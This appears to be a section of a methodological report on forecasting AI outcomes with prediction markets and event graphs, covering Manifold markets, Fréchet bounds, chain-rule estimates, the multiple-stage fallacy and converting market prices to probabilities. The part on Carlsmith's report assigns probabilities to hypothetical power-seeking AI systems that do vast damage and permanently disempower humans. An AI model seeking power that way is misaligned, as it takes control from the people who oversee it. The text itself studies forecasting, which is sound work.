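The market can't show whether the list made anyone more optimistic, because its prices are conditional on a good outcome and only divide the probability among the reasons for it. The number of options may still have influenced the prices. When Manifold showed 585 traders, one of them objected to prices below 0.5 percent because an even split would give each option about 6 percent. That standard depends on how finely Yudkowsky divided the list. In a copy of the market on Manifold with 17 options and 13 traders, five options stood at exactly 6 percent, the price an even split gives. Those prices probably reflect the length of the list more than anyone's beliefs. One of the 17 options was a joke about this bias, and at another time traders in Manifold's main market priced it at 3 percent, above several of the serious answers.

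Prices in the main market also moved in ways that are hard to connect with any news about AI. Option E, in which an AI with strange motives happens to create a happy universe, was at 3 percent when the market had 559 traders, 33 percent at 585 and 1.3 percent at 593. All three prices came after option E was clarified in July 2025. One trader described buying option E from 1 percent up to 8 percent, and another said the probabilities were "very easy to move".

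Manifold also hosted a version, with 349 traders, in which users wrote the answers. The leading answer, at 15 percent, was "We create a truth economy", which included a link to a market by a user called Krantz. "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" came second at 14 percent, followed by an insult to Yudkowsky at 12 percent. These three answers held 41 percent of the probability, and none describes an event that a planner could use. Letting anyone add nodes brought in new ideas, but it also let people advertise.

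Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, found Yudkowsky's original options "long, dense, and partly overlapping" and tagged them by features that several shared. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* lets traders bet on each tag separately, so more than one can be true. This solves the overlap problem, but the prices are no more convincing. With 25 traders, "Brakes hit" stood at 52 percent and "Brakes not hit" at 28 percent. If those are the only two possibilities, the prices should add up to 100 percent, not 80. Either the tags leave room for something in between, or traders had not corrected the prices.

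### Common failures and attempted remedies

When many people suggest events, some suggest nearly the same one. In the market with user-written answers, one answer has humanity coordinating to prevent unsafe AI and another has a permanent global moratorium, and a successful moratorium would satisfy both. Duplicates split the probability between them in a market that pays only one answer, and they can make one piece of evidence count twice in an event graph. McCaslin and colleagues dropped questions that closely resembled higher-ranked ones. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, collected research questions from 15 experts, merged equivalent answers by hand and returned the shorter list for rating. Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, built a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions and removes duplicates automatically. These steps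 save effort, but neither McCaslin's nor Gruetzemacher's team tested whether removing duplicates improved forecasts.

Missing branches are harder to spot than duplicates. Yudkowsky's catch-all option, which stood at 16 percent when the market had 593 traders, gives only a rough idea of how much they thought the list had left out. Interviews seem more informative because they identify the missing subjects. Concrete harms from AI made up 20 percent of the topics in FRI's interview questions but only 7 percent of those in a larger set from forecasting platforms. Alignment made up 20 percent and 12 percent, respectively.

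Loops arise because many real processes feed back on themselves. For example, better AI attracts investment, which produces better AI. If a contributor draws both arrows, the graph is no longer a Bayesian network. Giving the events dates removes the loop, because investment in 2027 then affects AI in 2028, which affects investment in 2029. FRI's trees avoid loops this way. This method always works because no arrow can point to an earlier date, but the map needs a new copy of each event for every period.

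When an event is described vaguely, it is hard to decide later whether it happened. By 2019, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, people could argue that up to half of the milestones from the 2009 workshop had already been reached. FRI's question writers tried to prevent such arguments by replacing general ideas with thresholds. Their question about AI shutting people out of society would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. A judge could probably apply that rule, but an interviewee worried about a subtler loss of control might no longer recognise the idea. Writing the questions was also slow, so FRI recommends writing only one or two per interview in future.

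Even a large group of contributors can share one outlook. McCaslin and colleagues found experts through their funders and their own networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction from AI above 10 percent, while the median expert in an earlier tournament had put it at 3 percent. The researchers added three less worried superforecasters to the interviews and had sceptics and worried experts score the questions separately. The experts valued questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did. But all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the worried participants were experts, so the difference could come from their training as easily as from their views on risk.

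FRI also tried having five of its colleagues and collaborators stand in for the experts when narrowing down the questions, but this worked badly. The researchers had randomly kept two of the questions that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters ranked in the bottom half, and the real experts gave one of them their second-highest score. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends an easier way to learn from people with a different outlook, which is to take another person's map and fill in one's own probabilities. Someone who does this may find an event worth adding to their own map, or discover that they disagree with the other person about which events matter, not just how likely those events are.

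## Computing a scenario's probability from an event graph

A planner who has a map of events and a probability for each one still doesn't know how likely any scenario is. A scenario needs several events to turn out a certain way together, and their separate prices don't reveal how often that happens. Take an invented example with three contracts:

- A: AI does most AI research by the end of 2030 (40 percent).
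- B: The United States and China sign a binding agreement on AI by the end of 2030 (15 percent).
- C: AI causes a major disaster by the end of 2032 (20 percent).

The planner is worried about a scenario in which A and C happen and B doesn't. If the three events were independent, the scenario's probability would be 0.40 × 0.85 (the chance of no agreement) × 0.20, or 6.8 percent. But the events are almost certainly connected. For instance, faster AI research might push governments into an agreement, and a disaster might be more likely without one.

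### The range that three prices allow

Out of 100 equally likely futures, 40 contain automated research (A), 15 contain an agreement (B) and 20 contain a disaster (C). The scenario can occur in at most 20 of them, because only 20 contain a disaster. It could occur in all 20, because even if every future with an agreement also had automated research, 25 futures would still have automated research and no agreement, and all 20 disasters could be among those. It could also occur in none, because all 20 disasters could be among the 60 futures without automated research. The three prices are therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 20 percent.

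These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If a scenario has n parts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all parts) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The upper bound holds because a scenario can't be more likely than its least likely part. The lower bound comes from adding up the chances that each part fails. In the example these are 60, 15 and 80 percent, which total 155 percent, so at least one part could fail in every possible future and the lower bound is zero. If each part had a 90 percent chance, at least one would fail in at most 30 percent of futures, so the scenario would be between 70 and 90 percent likely. The bounds are therefore informative when every part is nearly certain, which is rare in AI scenarios.

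Even if the prices of A, B and C were exactly right, the scenario could still have any probability in the range, so better forecasts of each one would not solve this problem.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The planner needs to know how each event changes the chances of the others. The chain rule of probability then gives the answer:

P(A and not B and C) = P(A) × P(not B, given A) × P(C, given A and not B).

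Suppose she thinks automated research would alarm both governments and raise the chance of an agreement from 15 to 25 percent, leaving a 75 percent chance of no agreement. She also thinks the chance of a disaster would be 35 percent if research were automated and there were no agreement. The scenario's probability is then 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.35 = 10.5 percent, about one and a half times the figure she got by assuming independence.

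The chain rule works in any order and doesn't require one event to cause the next, so the conditional probabilities are easy to misread. A disaster in 2028 would count towards C, although it could come before the automated research and might lead to the agreement. The 35 percent has to include such early disasters, as long as 2030 ends with A and without B. Someone who considers only the disasters that might follow in 2031 and 2032 is estimating a different probability. A planner could take these probabilities from conditional markets, but only if the prices can be trusted.

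### Leaving out arrows

Three yes-or-no events have eight combinations, and since the probabilities of these combinations sum to 1, seven numbers determine them all. A Bayesian network needs fewer if some arrows are left out. Suppose the planner adds a fourth event, a law that requires licences for large training runs. If its probability depends only on whether a disaster has happened, she needs two more numbers, one for each case. Without that assumption she would need eight more, one for each combination of A, B and C.

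Omitting some arrows distorts the result much more than omitting others. The table gives a full set of numbers for the invented example.

| AI does most AI research | Agreement | Chance of this combination | Chance of disaster, given the combination | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| No | No | 55% | 13% | 7.15% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
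| Total | | 100% | | 20% |

If the planner deletes the arrow from the agreement to the disaster, she must use the same chance of disaster in both top rows. That chance is 12.5/40, or 31.25 percent, and the scenario's probability falls from 10.5 to 9.4 percent. If she instead deletes the arrow from automated research to the disaster, the probability falls much further, to 6.2 percent.

Often nobody has estimated some of the probabilities. One way to fill the gap is to choose the set of probabilities that has the greatest entropy while fitting the known numbers. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all combinations of outcomes, measures how evenly the probability is spread. If the planner knows only the three original prices, this method treats the events as independent and gives 6.8 percent. If she also knows the chances, given A, of an agreement (25 percent) and of a disaster (31.25 percent), it gives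 9.4 percent, the same result as deleting the arrow between agreement and disaster.

In these cases, maximum entropy treats an unknown connection as no connection. Many AI events become more likely when AI progress is fast, so the method will probably underestimate scenarios that combine several of them. Reporting the range as well is safer. With those two conditional probabilities, 12.5 futures in 100 contain both automated research and a disaster, and at most 10 of those can contain an agreement. The scenario must therefore be between 2.5 and 12.5 percent likely. This range is half as wide as the original, so two well-chosen conditional questions can be more useful than further work on the three prices.

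### How errors build up

Small errors in the factors can become a large error in the product. Suppose 10.5 percent is correct, but the planner's three estimates are each a fifth too low. She multiplies 0.32 × 0.60 × 0.28 and gets 5.4 percent, about half the correct figure, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. With six factors, each a fifth too low, she would get about a quarter of the correct figure.

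Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. But one person's errors are likely to be in the same direction. For example, somebody who underestimates the pace of AI progress will probably set both the chance of automated research and the chance of a disaster too low.

The smallest probabilities need the most careful estimates, because an error of the same size changes the result by a larger proportion. In the example, adding five percentage points to the 75 percent raises the scenario's probability by a fifteenth, while adding them to the 35 percent raises it by a seventh. If a step has a 5 percent chance, adding five points doubles the scenario's probability.

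### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a calculation of this kind that many people have since repeated with their own numbers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, which roughly means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and they make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

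He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, conditional on the ones before. The probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, and he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He warned that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market and that the result was unstable. When he entered low and high estimates for the steps, the product ranged from roughly 1 to 40 percent.

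Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess the report and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* records that the forecasting company Good Judgment then asked 21 superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same steps.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
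|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
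| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |

Dividing the argument into steps shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed, which a single overall probability would have hidden. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower probabilities to the last three. They expected dangerous systems but also expected people to keep control.

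The products are harder to trust. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Garfinkel was surprised that his came to only 0.4 percent and said he would have predicted a couple of percent. The superforecasters gave 1 percent to all six steps being true, five times the product of their medians. Some of the superforecasters' gap may be an artefact, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. But in all three cases the product was lower than the more direct estimate, as critics of long chains would expect.

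### The multiple-stage fallacy

If a scenario requires six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones happened, the scenario's probability is only about 26 percent. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that such conditional probabilities are usually not right at every step, and that people who list many stages and multiply their probabilities tend to get an answer that is much too low.

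Yudkowsky's main example is an estimate that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent. The 25 percent figure is better evidence of a mistake than the 2 percent, because a single surprising result can't show that the original estimate was unreasonable at the start. The 25 percent figure shows that Silver set the later probabilities without accounting for what success in the earlier stages would reveal about Trump.

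Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the first, each of six steps has a 95 percent chance of success, and in the second, each has a 65 percent chance. Each step's overall chance is 80 percent, so multiplying as if the steps were independent gives a 26 percent chance that all six succeed. The correct figure is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41 percent. Anyone who has seen five steps succeed should think the first kind of world more likely and give the sixth step a 91 percent chance. People find it hard to revise their beliefs that far when they have only imagined the earlier successes.

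The same problem could affect the 0.4 percent estimate in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiply conditional probabilities that range from 16 to 95 percent, many of them set low because 2043 is so close. But if the early steps succeed in time, progress has probably been fast, and the later steps should look more likely to happen by 2043. They state that each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so the dispute is over whether they raised the later estimates enough.

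Yudkowsky's second complaint is that a chain ignores other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his figure a lower bound, though he doesn't think the missing routes account for most of the risk. Such routes can matter more in other estimates. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five steps and put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that people could also use an obedient AI to commit some horrific act. The blogger had considered this separately and given it 8 percent, about three times the result of his chain.

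Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps lowers the result almost automatically. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, points out that someone who is unsure about every step and gives each about 50 percent will get about 1 in 8 with three steps and 1 in 64 with six. His own probabilities for nearly the same outcome multiplied to 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six.

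Carlsmith had anticipated this objection and written a three-step version, which also gave about 5 percent. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also wrote a version about avoiding catastrophe, which gave 95 percent. Soares replied that this version was not an independent check, because it only restated the same chain by saying that humanity survives if any one step fails. He proposed a chain of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as having at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), alignment being fairly easy (75 percent) and researchers being competent and careful about it (60 percent). These illustrative numbers give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three went right.

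That answer is right, and it applies to both sides. A chain gives the full probability of an outcome only if every step is necessary. Otherwise, someone can make either side's outcome look unlikely by describing it as a list of requirements.

Multiplication is still a valid method despite these problems. Carlsmith defends it on the grounds that some claims have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Yudkowsky had mocked. Kaufman had made every step conditional on the earlier ones. He argues that listing steps helps people notice what could go wrong, and that businesses successfully use the method to predict what share of visitors to a website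 will become customers.

However, a business can measure how many people pass each step and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for the end of human control. Kaufman wanted many more examples before deciding whether the method helps in general, and neither he nor Yudkowsky offered a systematic comparison. In the meantime, a planner can estimate the scenario's probability directly, with a long chain, and with a short chain, and write a separate chain for the opposite outcome. If the answers differ widely, she should find out which step causes the difference before using any of them.

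### Checking for contradictions

Some mistakes in probability estimates can be found before the events resolve. The simplest check is for the conjunction fallacy, which is rating "A and B" as likelier than A alone. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that the fallacy occurs in at least 80 percent of judgements for some events and in very few for others. Dates need the same check, because "A by 2030" can't be likelier than "A by 2032".

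Conditional probabilities also have to agree with the unconditional ones. In the invented example,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) + P(not A) × P(B, given not A).

The first term is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 percent. The overall chance of an agreement is 15 percent, so the second term must be 5 percent, and the chance of an agreement without automated research must be 0.05/0.60, or about 8 percent. If the planner had written 20 percent for this last probability, the overall chance of an agreement would come to 22 percent instead of 15, and she would have to change at least one of her numbers.

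She can also check her estimates by working backward from a disaster. Dividing the scenario's probability, 10.5 percent, by the probability of a disaster, 20 percent, gives a 52.5 percent chance that a disaster, if it happens, will happen in a world with automated research and no agreement. If that seems much too high to her, she doesn't really believe the 35 percent she started with.

A linear program can check a longer list of numbers all at once. It searches for nonnegative probabilities for the eight combinations that sum to 1 and reproduce every number on the list. If no such set of probabilities exists, the numbers contradict one another. If many sets exist, the program can also find the lowest and highest probability the numbers allow for the scenario.

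Apparent contradictions sometimes come from wording. The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that the systems Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of AGI by then. Both estimates can be right, because Carlsmith's systems have to beat the best humans only at some tasks. Estimates can also pass every consistency check and still be wrong.

### Letting a market enforce consistency

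Traders can profit from contradictions between markets. Suppose a contract on "C" costs 20 cents and one on "A and C" costs 25 cents, even though "A and C" can't be more likely than "C". A trader buys "C" for 20 cents and bets against "A and C" for 75. At least one of these bets must pay $1, so she makes at least 5 cents on each pair. Her purchases push the prices back towards consistency. But fees could easily use up those 5 cents, and many contradictions involve more contracts than a trader is likely to compare.

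A combinatorial market like SciCast avoids such contradictions by calculating every price from one set of probabilities. An automated market maker, an algorithm through which people can trade at any time, recalculates the prices after each trade.

The calculation becomes very difficult as the number of events grows. With 300 events, there are more combinations of outcomes than atoms in the observable universe. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) analyses the most widely used pricing formula, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that calculating this rule's prices in combinatorial markets is "#P-hard", which in practice means that no known method is fast for every large market.

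A Bayesian network with few arrows can make the problem manageable, so *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) recommends limiting the complexity of the probabilities that the market stores. This also limits which bets the market can accept. In a knockout tournament, for example, certain popular bets leave the network's structure unchanged, but a bet on an arbitrary combination may add arrows between events that had none. If the market accepts enough of those bets, the network becomes too dense for the market to calculate probabilities.

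The operator could use approximate prices instead, but traders may find the errors and exploit them. According to *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020), this can cause large or even unlimited losses for the market maker. Researchers have worked out which approximations avoid the extra losses, so an operator has to choose one of those or restrict what people can bet on.

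## Turning one market price into a probability

The calculations so far used probabilities, but a planner who relies on markets starts with prices. A price can differ from the probability for six reasons: the gap between buying and selling prices, fees, answers whose prices don't add up to a dollar, the interest traders give up while they wait for the market to resolve, their attitudes to risk, and a tendency to overprice unlikely outcomes. The first two usually make a difference of a few percentage points at most. Over ten years, the lost interest alone can make a single price consistent with a range of probabilities almost 50 points wide.

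### Two prices and a fee

If the bid b is 34 cents and the offer a is 40 cents, Polymarket's midpoint, (a + b)/2, is 37 cents, or a probability of 37 percent. A trader expects to gain by buying at the offer only if she believes the chance is above 40 percent, and by selling at the bid only if she believes it is below 34 percent. The quote is therefore consistent with any belief from 34 to 40 percent.

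Fees widen this range. Polymarket charges whoever accepts an existing offer

fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p),

where C is the number of shares and p is their price. In November 2026 the rate for technology markets was 0.05. Buying "Yes" at 40 cents then costs another 1.2 cents, and buying "No" at 66 cents costs another 1.1, so the range grows to between 32.9 and 41.2 percent.

Kalshi's 2022 fee schedule uses the same formula with a rate of 0.07 and rounds the total fee up to the next cent. The rounding matters for small bets on unlikely events. A single contract at 1 cent carries a 1-cent fee, which doubles its cost, while 100 of them cost $1 plus a 7-cent fee.

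### Answers that don't add up to a dollar

When a market has several answers and only one can pay, the prices should add up to $1. If they don't, the simplest correction divides each price by the total:

pᵢ = πᵢ / (π₁ + … + πₙ).

Suppose four answers cost 45, 30, 25 and 10 cents, a total of $1.10. Dividing each price by 1.10 gives 40.9, 27.3, 22.7 and 9.1 percent. The planner could instead subtract the extra 10 cents equally from the four prices, which gives 42.5, 27.5, 22.5 and 7.5 percent. The second method hardly changes the middle two probabilities but lowers the smallest by almost a fifth.

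Sometimes the excess is just a fee. According to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*, the exchange ForecastEx builds a 1-cent fee into its prices, so "Yes" and "No" together always cost $1.01. If "Yes" costs 61 cents and "No" costs 40 cents, either method gives a probability of about 60 percent.

Neither method works if the answers overlap or omit a possible outcome. Dividing by the total would turn Manifold's 52 percent for "Brakes hit" and 28 percent for "Brakes not hit" into 65 and 35 percent, which would be a mistake if traders thought an outcome in between was possible.

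### Ten years of lost interest

Suppose a contract will resolve in ten years, traders can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on open positions. A dollar invested at 4 percent would grow to 1.04¹⁰, or about $1.48, in ten years, so a dollar received in ten years is worth 1/1.48, or about 68 cents, today.

Suppose every trader believes the event has a 60 percent chance and cares only about expected profit. To them, a "Yes" contract is worth about 41 cents (60 percent of 68 cents) and a "No" contract about 27 cents (40 percent of 68 cents). But the contracts can't sell at those prices. Anyone can exchange a "Yes" and a "No" for $1 at any time, so a trader who bought the pair for 68 cents would make 32 cents immediately. Such purchases push the two prices up until they total $1, and at least one contract then costs more than anyone thinks it is worth.

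These traders will buy "Yes" only below 41 cents and "No" only below 27 cents, which means a "Yes" price above 73 cents. When "Yes" costs between 41 and 73 cents, none of them will buy either side, so nobody corrects the price.

The planner has the opposite problem, because she sees the price and wants to know the belief. Let π be the price and let G be the growth of a dollar elsewhere, (1 + r)ᵀ for an interest rate r and a wait of T years. The traders' shared belief q can then be anywhere in the range

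1 − G(1 − π) ≤ q ≤ Gπ.

With a price of 50 cents and G = 1.48, the probability ranges from 26 to 74 percent. The width of the range is G − 1 unless it is cut off at 0 or 100 percent, so it is 4 percentage points for a one-year contract, 17 for four years and 48 for ten.

Low prices for distant events are especially hard to interpret. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen could pay 95 cents for "No" and collect $1 ten years later, but would earn only about 0.5 percent a year. Even if every trader were certain that the event wouldn't happen, none would have a reason to push the price of "Yes" below 32 cents. A planner who sees a price of 20 cents on a ten-year AI disaster contract can't tell from it whether anyone thinks the disaster will happen.

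Traders who disagree will still trade, but at a price of 50 cents, only those who think the probability is above 74 percent or below 26 percent have a reason to. People with moderate views therefore don't affect the price.

### Exchanges that pay interest

Some exchanges now pay traders while they hold positions. In December 2026 Kalshi was paying US users with an average balance of at least $250 a rate of 3.5 percent a year on cash and open positions. The programme launched at 4.05 percent, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, listed a similar payment of 3.13 percent on the ForecastEx contracts it offers in July 2026. Legal Sports Report's *Interactive Brokers Prediction Markets Review* gave the rate as 3.38 percent in November.

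Polymarket pays a 4 percent reward, but only on selected events. In March 2026 there were 13, including the 2028 US presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None was about AI. Polymarket pays the reward from its own treasury and reserves the right to cap it.

If Kalshi paid 3.5 percent interest for all ten years, the price stayed at 50 cents, and traders reinvested the interest at 4 percent, the range of shared beliefs would shrink from 26–74 percent to about 47–53 percent. But the range also depends on what traders could earn elsewhere. If they expected 7 percent a year from shares, it would be 26–74 percent again, even with Kalshi's interest.

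Traders also can't count on the interest payments, because the rate may fall and interest accrues on a position's current market value. A trader who buys at 50 cents and sees the price drop to 20 then earns interest on only 20 cents, even if she turns out to be right.

### Whose belief the price measures

Even without fees or delays, a market price can differ from traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) shows this with a model in which traders care only about expected profit, each has a fixed budget, and budgets are unrelated to beliefs. Every trader then bets the whole budget on one side, however small the expected gain. If a "Yes" contract costs π dollars, each pair of contracts brings in π from a "Yes" buyer and 1 − π from a "No" buyer, so π equals the share of the money bet on "Yes". Because budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this is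 also the share of traders who think the chance is higher than π.

Manski's example is a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003, which cost 75 cents in October 2002. In the model, this price means that 75 percent of traders thought the chance was above 75 percent, but it doesn't determine how far above. If those traders were all barely above 75 percent and everyone else was at zero, the average belief was about 56 percent. If they were all certain and everyone else was barely below 75 percent, the average was about 94 percent. In general, at a price of π dollars, the average lies between π² and 2π − π².

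Manski notes that this range is narrowest for prices near $0 or $1. That is true in percentage points, but at low prices the range is wide in relative terms, which matters to anyone multiplying small probabilities. At a price of 5 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.25 to 9.75 percent, a 39-fold difference.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, also economists, replied that few people would bet everything they have on a small advantage. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, found conditions under which the price equals the average belief exactly. Traders must have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Their wealth must be unrelated to their beliefs, and the event must not affect their wealth except through the bet. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

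x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, or bets against the event if the result is negative.

Suppose half the traders think an event has a 40 percent chance, half think it has a 20 percent chance, and each has $1,000. At a price of 30 cents, each trader in the first group wants to buy 476 contracts, for about $143, and each trader in the second group wants to sell 476. Buyers and sellers therefore match at 30 cents, the average belief. In Manski's model, the same traders bet their full $1,000, and the price settles at about 40 cents.

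If traders' wealth and beliefs are related, the price in the logarithmic model is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Giving the more confident traders $3,000 each raises the price from 30 to 35 cents. Weighting by wealth could improve the forecast if accurate traders have grown rich, but it could also just reflect who happened to have money.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz then tried other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief. Bolder traders moved the price towards 50 cents, while more cautious ones moved it towards $0 or $1. The gap between the price and the average belief was generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents, and it grew when beliefs were more spread out.

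Their evidence from real markets mostly supports this. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62 percent of people expected him to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief consistent with both figures was between 54 and 59 percent. They also compared market prices with forecasts of American football games by an average of 1,320 people per game. The prices were close to the average forecast, though slightly further from 50 percent.

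Prices of AI contracts are harder to convert into probabilities. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates that multiply to probabilities from 0.4 to 44 percent, far more disagreement than a 10-point spread. Many of the events planners worry about also have low prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices may be less reliable in both situations.

### Bets as insurance

Hedging, which their conditions rule out, can also move a price a long way. Suppose a dollar would be worth k times as much to a trader if the event happened as it would if it didn't. She is willing to buy until

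π/(1 − π) = k × q/(1 − q).

Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will eliminate most programming jobs by 2030. If that would leave her poor enough for a dollar to matter twice as much, k is 2. The odds on the right are 2 × 0.20/0.80, or 0.5, so she will pay up to 33 cents for the contract as insurance, even though she thinks it has only a 20 percent chance of paying.

The opposite happens if the event would make money less useful. An investor who expects to be rich if AI succeeds might have a k of ½, and would pay only 11 cents despite the same 20 percent belief. Contracts on human extinction are the extreme case, because nobody could collect on them. Nobody can look up the right k for a whole market, so a planner can only try several values and see how much the implied probability changes.

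### How prices have compared with outcomes

A planner needs to know whether prices match outcomes as well as whether they match beliefs. In a calibrated market, contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out about 70 percent of the time. Researchers have long found a favourite-longshot bias in betting markets, in which bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones cost too little.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for this bias in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, covering 429,000 yes-or-no contracts up to the end of 2025. He grouped the Kalshi trades by subject, time left and size, and left out prices below 5 cents or above 95. For each group he fitted the equation

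log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price,

where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices were accurate. A slope above 1 means they were too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

To apply a slope, the planner converts the price to log-odds, multiplies by the slope, and converts the result back to a probability. For political contracts a week before resolution, the slope was 1.83. A price of 70 cents has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.55, which corresponds to odds of 4.71 and a probability of 4.71/5.71, or about 82.5 percent. The same calculation turns a price of 30 cents into a probability of about 17.5 percent.

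The table gives some of the Kalshi slopes. The last column starts with a price of 10 cents and applies the slope for contracts more than a month from resolution, with a = 0.

| Subject | Under 1 hour left | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month | 10 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 4.8% |
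| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 10.8% |

Prices far from resolution were generally too close to 50 cents. The slope, averaged over all the groups, was 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 more than a month before. Le also found the political bias without the equation, by comparing prices directly with outcomes. Political contracts at 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89 percent, and weather contracts at the same price to about 69 percent.

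The interest traders forgo can't explain much of the political bias, because at 4 percent a year it accounts for only about a third of a percentage point over a month. Le suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions may keep political prices near the middle, but he can't identify the cause from his data. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was also higher for large trades, at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts compared with 1.19 for single contracts. On Polymarket the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

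### Why these slopes may not fit AI

Le's study has no AI category. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "Other", along with celebrity events and memes, and he did not estimate a separate slope for them. To correct an AI price, a planner has to use a slope estimated for another subject, and the table shows how much the corrected probability depends on the choice.

The slope also depends on the exchange. For political contracts more than a month from resolution, it was 1.73 on Kalshi but 1.08 on Polymarket, so a price of 10 cents becomes a probability of 2.2 percent on Kalshi and 8.5 percent on Polymarket. Slopes also varied within politics. Those for contracts on state governors ranged from 1.19 to 4.02 depending on the time left, and those for the Trump administration from 0.54 to 1.64. When Le left out a whole subject and predicted its slopes from the others, the predictions were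 poor. A planner faces the same task with AI.

The time categories are another problem because "over 1 month" groups a contract with five weeks left with one that has three years left. The Kalshi data begin in July 2021 and the Polymarket data in March 2023, so neither can show how a ten-year contract performs. Contracts still open at the end of 2025, including most of those about transformative AI, have no outcomes to compare with their prices.

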